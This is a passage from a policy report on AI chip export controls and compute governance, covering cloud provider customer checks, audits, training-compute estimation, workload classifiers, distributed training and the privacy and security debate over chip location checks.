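The provider should repeat the check every year or so, and whenever the owner, the payer or the size of the order changes. If a Shenzhen group buys a Kuala Lumpur start-up that rents 1,000 H100s, the chips, the staff and even the program may be the same the next day, but the customer now has a Chinese ultimate parent and its provider needs a licence. A contract could require the customer to announce such a sale in advance. Since some customers will not do so, the provider should also monitor company registries.

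Providers can afford to thoroughly check any customer that reaches the threshold of 759 H100s. At $3 an hour for each GPU, renting that many costs about $1.6 million for a 30-day month. If a full check takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $4,000, or about 0.25% of the first month's bill. The same check on a student who rents one GPU for an evening would cost far more than the rental. A provider could ask small customers only for a verified name and payment method, and begin the full check at perhaps a tenth of the threshold, or 76 H100s. Starting well below the threshold would give it time to notice a customer that is growing, or several small customers that are linked.

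### Shell companies and subletting

KYC checks work best on customers that have no reason to lie. A company registry lists the legal owner of the shares, who may be a nominee holding them for someone else. In many countries, the registry publishes what the company files without verifying it. A careful provider can therefore collect a genuine certificate, passport and bank statement and still not know who will use the chips.

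One large user can also appear as many small ones. If a restricted company needs 3,000 H100s and ten apparently unrelated companies each rent 300, every account is at about 40% of the threshold. The provider may be able to connect them through a common payer, shared administrators, or accounts that start and stop work at the same time, but only if all ten are its customers. If they use ten different providers, no provider has enough information to see the pattern, and no authority currently collects the customer records in one place.

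Subletting creates a similar problem with fewer companies. A provider might rent 1,000 GPUs to a Singapore reseller, which divides them among its own customers. The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so the provider cannot ignore those customers, but it has no contract with them and may not know their names. The reseller has reason to keep their names secret, because the provider could otherwise offer them a lower price. One solution is for the reseller to give its customer list to an independent checker, who tells the provider only whether any customer is restricted.

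The customer may also be working on someone else's behalf. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted company, which would seem to include computing used by a Singapore contractor to train a model for a restricted client in Beijing. The contractor is the real tenant, its papers are in order, and nobody from the client logs in, so KYC checks could reveal the arrangement only if the provider asked who had commissioned the work and got an honest answer.

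The checks are still useful, because a customer who wants to hide behind a front company has to find people willing to run it, give it a plausible business and keep its story consistent over several years of renewals. Most careless customers would not go to that trouble, but a determined state-backed developer would, since a few companies cost very little compared with a computing bill of $20 million a year.

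### What an independent audit adds

A provider has little financial incentive to discover that a large customer is restricted. A customer renting 2,000 H100s at $3 an hour each pays almost $53 million a year, which the provider may lose if its compliance staff investigate the customer. An outside auditor has less to lose, particularly if the provider cannot choose or dismiss the auditor.

The auditor should select customers from the billing records rather than the KYC files, because the KYC files would omit any customer that the provider never checked. For each selected customer, the auditor would get new copies of the registry documents from their source, trace the payments to the account that funded them, and speak to the customer's technical staff. The auditor could also apply to the provider as a fictitious customer with an obvious flaw, such as an unexplained third-party payer, to see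 whether anyone asks about it.

Random sampling is less effective at finding fronts than at finding missing chips. Suppose five of a provider's 200 customers are fronts and the auditor examines 40 of them at random. The chance of picking at least one front is about 68%. If the auditor recognises only half of the fronts examined, the chance of discovering any falls to about 41%.

The auditor can do better by starting with the largest customers. A provider with 10,000 H100s can have at most 13 customers using 759 or more at the same time. Examining all 13, at 40 hours each, would take 520 hours, or about three months of one person's work. The auditor could then check whether someone had split a large order across smaller accounts by examining a random sample of those accounts and searching for shared payers and addresses.

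An audit also produces evidence for later. If BIS asks in 2028 what a provider knew in 2026, a dated report by an outsider is more convincing than the provider's own file, which it could have edited since. The report can show whether the provider checked its customers, though it cannot prove that they were genuine.

### The first weeks under the rule

The most visible early effect was on shipments. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) cites a 26 November Financial Times report that Nvidia had told server builders to stop sending machines with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro then told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The FT's three sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. Brazil was not on the reported list, although shipments there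 need the same licence.

The halt seems to be a response to the five-country licence, and it affects honest buyers as much as anyone else. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, reports that banks had stopped about $500 million in loans to the company Aolani. One cloud executive told the FT there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence. The summary also cites a CNBC report that more Nvidia GPUs were appearing on resale markets. If the rule leads owners to sell chips, there will be more changes of holder to trace, at least for a while.

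Under the rule's text, the 90-day deadline to prove that no users are restricted applies only to data centres that were already providing significant computing to restricted companies. AIAIAI.FYI says it applies to cloud providers in the region generally. With little official guidance, some providers may follow this stricter version.

Before the rule, Nvidia reportedly demanded that cloud providers do at least 51% of their business outside China. Its sales staff passed the instruction on orally, and only for new contracts, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called for a "non-discriminatory business environment".

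Complying with Nvidia's reported 51% condition is no substitute for a KYC check, because a provider can meet the condition and still exceed the legal threshold. A company with 10,000 H100s could satisfy Nvidia while renting 4,900 to Chinese customers, which is more than six times the legal threshold. A company with 1,000 H100s that rents 700 to Chinese customers would break Nvidia's condition without needing a remote-access licence.

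Lawyers also worry about what the rule implies for past shipments. Morrison Foerster says it contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones and says that exporting advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters already required a licence. If "for" included chips that a Malaysian cloud company bought to serve a Chinese tenant, some past shipments might have been illegal. That would be hard to reconcile with the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and Wiley says US export controls did not previously bar this kind of remote access. Companies that relied on the opinions have good reason to raise the point in their comments.

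John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, supported the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it "an important step" and said the most advanced US chips were not for sale to China. The rule only partly closes the loophole, since Chinese companies can still rent below the threshold and, apparently, rent any amount inside the United States.

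### The Remote Access Security Act and the 2024 proposal

Two older initiatives could fill part of that gap, but neither is in force. The first is the Remote Access Security Act, a bill from Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican. It would amend the main US export-control statute to let BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export. ABC News reports that the House has passed the bill, but the Senate does not appear to have approved it.

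The bill would still matter even though BIS has acted. Section 744.24 depends on treating a change in a chip's use as a transfer, and a company could argue in court that this stretches a law about exports to cover a service. Explicit authority from Congress would weaken that argument considerably. It would also let BIS regulate access to chips in Virginia, where there is no export or foreign transfer to license. But the bill mainly grants authority, so nothing would change for a US cloud company until BIS wrote further rules.

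The second initiative is a Commerce Department proposal from January 2024 that would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, establish who ultimately owned each customer, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

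Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. The identification duty is based on a 2021 executive order about malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty depended on a 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so Commerce would need another legal basis to revive that duty.

Unlike section 744.24, the proposal has no TPP threshold for identification. A US provider would have had to identify a foreign customer renting ten GPUs as well as one renting a thousand, which would have made it easier to notice ten small accounts with the same owner. This requirement would also have been more work for providers and more intrusive for their customers, most of whom will never rent enough computing to concern an export-control agency.

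## Estimate use from cloud and data-centre records

Once a cloud provider knows who a customer is, its ordinary business records can show how much computing the customer could have done, and sometimes what kind. Providers already keep most of these records because they need them to bill customers and maintain their machines.

### What a provider records

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers commonly collect most of the records below, though only some keep detailed readings from each chip.

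| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment log | Which chips each account had, and when | Whether the chips were busy |
| Bill | Chip-hours, and who paid | Actual use, if the customer pays a flat fee |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines worked on the same job | What they sent each other |
| Traffic in and out of the site | Whether outside users or another site took part | The content, which is usually encrypted |
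| Power draw | Whether machines were busy or idle | What they were computing |
| Chip utilisation and memory use | How hard each chip worked, often second by second | The program, the data and the model |

A provider can collect all of these records without reading the customer's code or data. The customer can hardly alter the first two, because the provider creates them. The customer can change the patterns in the others by running its program differently, but this usually slows the program down.

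Providers have much less information about bare-metal rentals, in which the customer gets whole servers and installs its own operating system. The provider still has the assignment log, the network switches and the power meters, but it may be unable to read the chips' utilisation unless the customer agrees to run monitoring software.

A company that leases a whole building may bring its own chips and switches. The landlord then has little more than an electricity bill, which it can use to estimate the maximum number of chips the tenant could be running, but not to identify who uses them. If the tenant is itself a cloud company, the tenant has the useful records, and an auditor has to request them from it.

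### From chip-hours to operations

Avellar and Grunewald give this formula for the computing a customer has done:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use

Utilisation here means the share of the chip's peak speed that a program achieves. It is well below 100% in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. For 1,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation:

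1,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^24

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They impose extra duties, such as safety evaluations, on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. At this rate, the customer would need almost ten months to reach that threshold. But the cloud provider may have to guess the utilisation, and it may not know whether the program used 16-bit numbers or 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

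| Assumption for 1,000 H100s | Operations in 30 days | Days to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% utilisation, 16-bit | 5.1 × 10^23 | 585 |
| 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^24 | 293 |
| 60% utilisation, 16-bit | 1.5 × 10^24 | 195 |
| 40% utilisation, 8-bit | 2.1 × 10^24 | 146 |

A customer that rented these chips for 200 days could therefore be well below or well above the threshold. Measurements from the chips would narrow the range, but the "GPU utilization" figure in Nvidia's standard tool is a poor measure of how much computation they did. It gives the share of time in which the GPU was running anything, so it can read 100% while the program achieves 40% of peak speed.

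Published estimates also differ in their assumptions. Heim and colleagues calculated that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but they do not state the peak speed they assumed. At the 16-bit speed used above, that cluster would deliver about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 chips would be enough for the run.

The guidelines on general-purpose models from the European Commission (2025) include an annex on estimating training compute. According to the law firm note BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a developer may either track its GPU use or calculate the operations from the model's architecture. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example of each. In the first, 370,000 hours on H100s come to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, which implies a utilisation of about 49%.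 In the second, a model with 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) learns from 3.3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22

A cloud provider normally doesn't know a model's parameter count or the number of tokens it was trained on, so it can use only the first method. An auditor who obtains both estimates can compare them. If the bill implies ten times as many operations as the declared model needed, the developer may have used the rest for experiments, failed runs, serving users or a second model, and should be able to say which.

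The EU threshold applies to one model, while the provider's total covers everything the customer ran, so no single training run on those chips can have used more compute than the total. If the total is below the threshold, no training run on those chips exceeded it. A total above the threshold is only a reason to investigate further, because it may combine several smaller workloads.

### Telling training from everyday use

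Some clues to how chips are being used can be found without special software. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run to occupy tens of thousands of linked chips, keep them at a fairly steady load and exchange little data with the internet. During inference, the everyday use of a trained model, the model constantly exchanges data with its users, and its load rises and falls with demand.

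Classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort jobs, can do better. Older classifiers were about 95% accurate at telling AI jobs apart on a research dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a more demanding test. They recorded nine routine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, finding 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the other work.

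Those errors would still matter to a provider with few training customers. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 large jobs are training. The classifier would flag nearly all 20, but also about 30 of the other 980, so about three in five flags would be false. Watching each job for longer before acting might not fix this, because a program that resembles training for 30 seconds may well resemble it for a week.

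Rahman and Tajdari also wrote 20 ways to disguise training and tested each on a classifier that had not been trained on it. Detection averaged 92% but fell to 43% for the hardest disguise, which they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. When the disguised training ran on several GPUs at once, a setup more relevant to large models, detection was at least 99.6%. But their biggest machines had eight GPUs, so this result may not hold for a cluster of thousands.

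All these results assume that the readings are genuine. This is reasonable if a cloud provider is checking a customer who cannot tamper with the provider's monitoring, but much less reasonable if an outside auditor is checking the provider, which could send false readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would then need protected counters and signed reports, and the monitoring software would need protection from tampering.

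An auditor could instead measure the current a chip draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters, which never happens in inference.

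The experiment also tested four disguises, each with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifiers caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. They caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule aimed at the parameter update. The experiment used a single GPU, and every recording of ordinary training contained a complete update. Updates may be further apart in a very large run, in which case the auditor would need longer recordings. Someone would also have to install and guard the probes.

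The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a customer using them would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same training. The extra hours would appear on the bill. Even a classifier that is sometimes fooled is therefore useful, because disguising a run to evade it makes the run easier to find by counting chips.

Reinforcement learning could be a bigger problem than deliberate disguise. The model produces many answers and learns from scores on them, so much of the work is inference. Neither study lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs. More labelled measurements would help. The *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, from the US government laboratory NLR, provides power readings for training and inference on different numbers of machines.

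*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) considers the harder case in which an auditor trusts neither the server nor the GPU. It proposes tests that measure delays and memory behaviour that change when a GPU is busy. These tests give evidence of how heavily a GPU is being used. That is less information than a classifier provides, but it could show that a machine is in use when its owner has declared it idle.

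### A compute provisioning audit

An audit of cloud use checks whether the computing a provider says it supplied matches the chips it has. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the provider collects its bills and assignment logs, applies the formula to each customer, and compares the sum with the total chip-hours it billed. The provider reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective but fairly intrusive, so they suggest limiting it to large customers in high-risk places.

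Since the provider does the calculations, the auditor should also take a sample of the raw logs and compare them with invoices and bank receipts. The most useful comparison is with the number of chips installed, which has to come from an inspection or a registry and not from the billing system. Suppose a data centre has 4,000 H100s. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, its records might look like this:

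| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Installed capacity (4,000 × 720) | 2,880,000 |
| Billed to customers | 2,300,000 |
| Provider's own use | 180,000 |
| Under repair | 90,000 |
| Idle | 210,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

The unexplained hours are equivalent to 139 chips running all month. They could come from a logging error, an unrecorded customer or chips that have left the building. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform 1.4 × 10^23 operations in a month, so the gap would have to continue for nearly six years to hide a training run of 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. An auditor enforcing only that threshold could tolerate the gap. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and the same gap could hide a run of that size in about seven months.

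Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, base much of their approach to verification on having a data centre account for enough of its chip-hours to show that too few remain for a forbidden run. They doubt that power readings alone could classify the work reliably if a government were trying to hide it. Inspectors might need temporary access to the code, or might rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust.

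If the provider billed for 3 million chip-hours, more than the chips in its inventory could supply, it either charged two customers for the same chips at the same time or has chips missing from the inventory.

A dishonest provider could also record a secret job as idle time. The 210,000 idle hours are equivalent to 292 chips sitting idle for a 30-day month. A busy H100 draws up to 700 watts, and an idle one perhaps a tenth of that. If those chips were working, the site would draw about 180 kilowatts more than expected from its logs. Meters on individual racks should reveal this, but the building's total might not, because 180 kilowatts is under 4% of the roughly 5 megawatts that the servers can draw.

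"Own use" needs close attention because no customer receives a bill for it. Many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the owner. Heim and colleagues point out that the developer and the owner may then both gain from false reports.

Reports every six months are also slow. A customer with 10,000 H100s could pass 10^25 operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation, and the auditor might not learn of it until five months later. A provider could send an immediate notice whenever a customer had enough chips to reach 10^25 operations within, say, 90 days. A customer would need about 3,250 H100s to do this at 40% utilisation.

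### Work split between providers or sites

A customer could rent those 3,250 H100s from five providers, 650 from each. After 90 days each provider would have supplied about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. Each would also stay below the 759 H100s at which the US remote-access rule applies. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. The customer can run the parts of the training run at the same time, or one after another by passing the partly trained model from one provider to the next.

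In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that providers could detect this if they pooled their records. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, and that all of them identify their customers, measure each job and report large ones to each other or to a central body. These reports could use customer codes in place of names, and would make it easy to add up one customer's use across providers. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They would count the system a success if it forced a hidden run to take three years or more.

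Providers do not yet share records in this way. Avellar and Grunewald suggest copying the arrangement under which US banks exchange information about suspected fraud. Without such sharing, Kryś and colleagues think detection will be hard, though a provider might notice unusual volumes of data going to particular internet addresses (*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025).

Until recently, splitting a training run between distant sites was impractical because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data at every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes in compressed form. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who uses such methods to avoid registering any site. The developer has about two years, and each site has at most the computing power of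 16 H100s, the limit in the treaty draft, and an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connection.

| Operations | Where the threshold applies | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Operations for an equally good model at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Treaty draft | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

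The last column matters as much as the cost. Small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the developer trains a small one for longer than is efficient. A developer who spent $3.8 billion to pass 10^26 operations would get a model that an efficient data centre could match with about a fifth of the operations. The method is therefore a serious threat to the lower thresholds, but using it to pass the highest would be very expensive.

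Rahman's upper figures are also extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used at most 16 copies of the model. But the field is moving quickly. In July 2025, the largest models Kryś and colleagues could cite had only 10 billion parameters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if this continues, authorities could lose the ability to physically detect the largest training runs within a decade.

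Seferis and Fist describe a customer who rents from a few large companies that keep records, while Rahman describes a developer who owns the chips and keeps them in places with no cloud provider. This difference explains most of their apparent disagreement. The main question is whether large providers remain necessary. If 34 small clusters are enough, a customer could rent each from a different neocloud, and a reporting system limited to the ten biggest companies would miss them all.

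Watching internet traffic would probably not help much, because these runs can use less data than an ordinary household connection carries. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states. Buying 75,000 chips unnoticed would be difficult. Rahman also recommends registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half. Rewards for whistleblowers could also help, because running hundreds of sites takes many staff.

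Limits on data links are more promising inside a data centre that inspectors can visit. Scher and Thiergart propose letting a group of perhaps 128 chips communicate freely with each other while limiting the group's outside connection to a rate that is high enough to answer users but too low for training. In Rahman's simulation, cutting each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raised the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. The limit would have to be this tight to have much effect, because at 30 megabits per second the same run cost only $119 million.

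### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks help enforce laws against money laundering. Providers would secure the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report, and cut off any that broke the rules. A provider would normally report to the regulator only when it had reason to suspect a violation, so the regulator would not receive data on every customer's usage.

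The United States seemed to be moving in this direction when a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The Commerce Department then proposed the rule on identifying foreign cloud customers, which Fist described in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* as one of the first big regulatory moves to come out of the order. Neither the order nor the proposed rule is in effect today.

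The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, both now in force, rely on developers to estimate their own training compute. *FLOP around and find out* notes that the laws' compute thresholds depend entirely on these self-reports. Neither law requires the cloud company to check the estimates against its billing records. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines how to verify both declared and undeclared training runs.

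The US remote-access rule of November 2026 comes closest to the proposal, because data centres must now investigate some customers and may have to refuse them. But it does not require the usage reports that Avellar and Grunewald describe. Some companies may go further voluntarily. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a framework in February 2026 meant to show how customers use its computing.

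The pending Remote Access Security Act could extend these duties. If BIS used the new powers, cloud providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie also presents the case for leaving cloud access open, which is that it keeps customers for American companies, preserves leverage for later and lets the US government see what Chinese technology companies are doing. That last benefit depends on someone examining the records, but a provider can currently hold years of detailed logs on a Chinese customer's training runs without any general duty to analyse them or tell the government what they show.

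## Protect privacy and security while tracing chips

A company that lets others trace its chips also reveals information about its business. Suppose a neocloud in Johor has 4,000 GPUs and registers another 20,000 at an address it has never used. Anyone who can search the registry can see where the company is expanding and that it will soon have six times as many GPUs. A rival could approach its customers before the new site opens, and the owner of the neighbouring land could raise the price.

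### What each check discloses

| Check | What it discloses | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's identity and firmware version | The verifier, and usually Nvidia |
| Chip registry | Stock, suppliers, addresses, dates of purchase | The authority that runs the registry |
| Site inspection | Layout, cooling, security arrangements | The inspectors and readers of their report |
| Delay-based location check | Network address, greatest possible distance, whether the chip is on | The landmark's operator |
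| Fleet Intelligence | Hardware, software versions, network details, load | Nvidia |
| KYC check | Owners, directors, payments, business plans | The cloud provider and its auditor |
| Usage logs | Which customer ran something large, and when | The cloud provider and its auditor |

A location check adds little to what the verifier already has, because the licence file or the registry normally contains the chip's declared address. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, discloses much more. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists 45 items that describe each machine, including its name, its public and private internet addresses, and the serial numbers of its disks. Nvidia gives a maintenance reason for each item, and most are sensible. But an attacker could use the listed software versions to find out which security fixes a machine lacks, and a machine's name can reveal the customer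 or project it serves, because some operators name machines that way.

The service also collects regular readings of clock speeds and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needed a reading every second to recognise training, so Fleet Intelligence's default of one a minute may be too infrequent for it. Anyone with the data could still see if a customer had filled the memory of 2,000 GPUs for six weeks.

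Nvidia runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, so some neoclouds are reporting this information to a competitor. Nvidia also plans to collect anonymous fault data from the enrolled machines to build models that predict failures. Predicting failures may be useful to everyone, but it is a second use for data that neoclouds outside the United States must now supply for export compliance.

Monitoring data can also reach outsiders by accident. Lava found the B300s on China Telecom's network through Nvidia monitoring software that had no password. The Fleet Intelligence agent can serve its readings to other programs in a similar way, according to Nvidia's documentation (2026), so operators would need to secure that connection too.

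### Personal data, trade secrets and state secrets

The location of an AI chip seldom affects personal privacy, because most are in company data centres, whose addresses do not show where any particular person lives or works. A researcher with an H100 at home would be an exception, but a tracing scheme could avoid most such cases by exempting people who own only a few chips.

KYC files contain passport copies, shareholders' names and sometimes directors' home addresses. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, but not about companies as such. A provider in Frankfurt can therefore record that a company rents 1,000 H100s, but it needs a lawful reason to copy the director's passport. A US export rule does not count as a "legal obligation" because that ground covers only EU and member-state law. The provider would probably have to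 rely on its "legitimate interests" and weigh them against the director's. It would also have to delete the copy once it no longer needed it, and a demand from BIS would not by itself entitle it to send the file to the US.

Singapore and Malaysia each have a Personal Data Protection Act that imposes broadly similar duties. Singapore's act exempts business contact details from most of them, so a director's office telephone number is easier to handle than a passport number. The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, though California and several other states have their own. China bars companies from giving personal data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval, so an honest Chinese tenant may be unable to answer some of an auditor's questions.

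Privacy law does little to protect a company's expansion plans or customer list. Companies instead rely on contracts and on the US export-control statute, which generally keeps licence applications confidential. An international registry would need its own confidentiality rules, because several governments would hold the data and some of those governments own companies that compete with the registered companies.

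A defence ministry may also not want anyone to know that it has 5,000 GPUs, or where they are. According to CAIS Action Fund, the Chip Security Act, the US bill on location checks, would let isolated sites rely on audits or on certification by a US-headquartered company. A military site could then stay off the network, but the auditors would need security clearance, and an allied government might not want them to be American.

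### The security case against location features

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, argues that the bill would make American chips less secure. Nvidia sells the same models to smugglers' front companies and to hospitals, banks and armed forces. If attackers discovered a flaw in the location software, they could use it to find sensitive machines anywhere, or perhaps to break into them. Old chips would be a particular problem, because security teams already struggle to fix equipment that manufacturers no longer support.

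A central database would also attract attackers. A thief might learn from it that a warehouse in Penang was holding 200 eight-GPU servers until a new data centre opened. At $400,000 each, the servers would be worth $80 million. An intelligence service might be more interested in the owner and address of every large cluster in a rival country.

The Center also worries that governments will ask for more once a channel exists. It points out that the Senate version of the bill would have the Commerce and Defense departments study further mechanisms, including ways to verify a chip's workload or reduce its performance. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional, read-only service and has since required foreign neoclouds to use it, though the software did not become more powerful in that time.

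Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues mainly against built-in remote controls, which it says would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares to a dealer keeping a remote control for a car's parking brake. But Nvidia accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user", and a delay-based check done in software is much closer to those than to a built-in remote control. If the check is optional, however, a smuggler will switch it off unless failing to respond carries a penalty.

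Nvidia may privately consider the bill's tracking requirements more feasible than its trade association does. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Even if accurate, Foster's account does not address the security objections.

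Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the authorities to decrypt calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how a user could lock the authorities out. Each call carried a data field that the authorities needed for decryption, and the chip used only a 16-bit checksum to tell whether the field was genuine. By trying about 65,000 fakes, a user could expect to find one that the chip would accept. The Center wrongly says that this flaw allowed unauthorised access through the back door. The Clipper chip is a good example of a government access scheme that buyers rejected, but the flaw is better evidence that people can evade a mandatory check than that outsiders can exploit one.

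### Testing the supporters' replies

CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check would reuse the attestation already built into modern GPUs and would need only a software update. This is largely true of the H100 and later chips but not of the A100, and even on newer chips someone has to write, install and maintain software that responds to the landmark. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface". That seems reasonable for a neocloud that already sends attestations to Nvidia, but less convincing for a bank whose GPU servers currently accept no messages from outside.

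The Center also expects location checks to slow chips down and use more power. The exchange should have almost no effect on either. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to sign an answer and signs 20 a day would spend 0.6 seconds a day signing. Confidential-computing mode could have a much larger effect if the operator had to leave it on. In Nvidia's own tests, it reduced throughput by up to 7.5%. For a fleet of 10,000 GPUs renting at $3 an hour each, a 7.5% loss would be almost $20 million a year. Rule writers should therefore specify whether the mode has to stay on between checks.

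Supporters also say that the check reveals a location only to within about 50 miles (80 km). A circle with that radius covers about 20,000 square kilometres, 27 times the area of Singapore, so the location alone would not let a thief find a warehouse. But the landmark also receives the server's internet address, which may identify the building's network, so privacy also depends on how the check's operator handles that address.

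CAIS Action Fund adds that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering, with no live feed to any agency. This would limit routine surveillance, but the government could still obtain the data. US investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in 2025, and they could ask for location records in the same way. Foreign customers therefore have reason to assume that anything Nvidia stores may end up in an American investigation.

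The reply about workloads is stronger, because a landmark sends a random number and receives a signature, and neither contains anything about the customer's program or data. CAIS Action Fund also points out that chip companies already collect more revealing information, such as power use. That is a fair criticism of Nvidia, but it is also a reason to keep the location check separate from the telemetry. A neocloud could then prove where its GPUs were without reporting how busy they were.

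### China's questions about the H20

The clearest evidence of how a buyer might react comes from China and concerns a chip that Nvidia said had no tracking feature. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that about two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit documents. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely.

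According to Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks*, the regulator gave two reasons: US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" was mature. The bill had not passed at that point, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before, had recommended only that the government explore location checks.

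Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Under the laws that the regulator cited, Nvidia could have been fined at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was the more serious threat. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed one after less than two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. Other Chinese companies then became wary of Micron.

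H20 sales could suffer even without such a review. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August 2025 Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging the chip's use, most strongly for government and national-security work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another of Nvidia's chips for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

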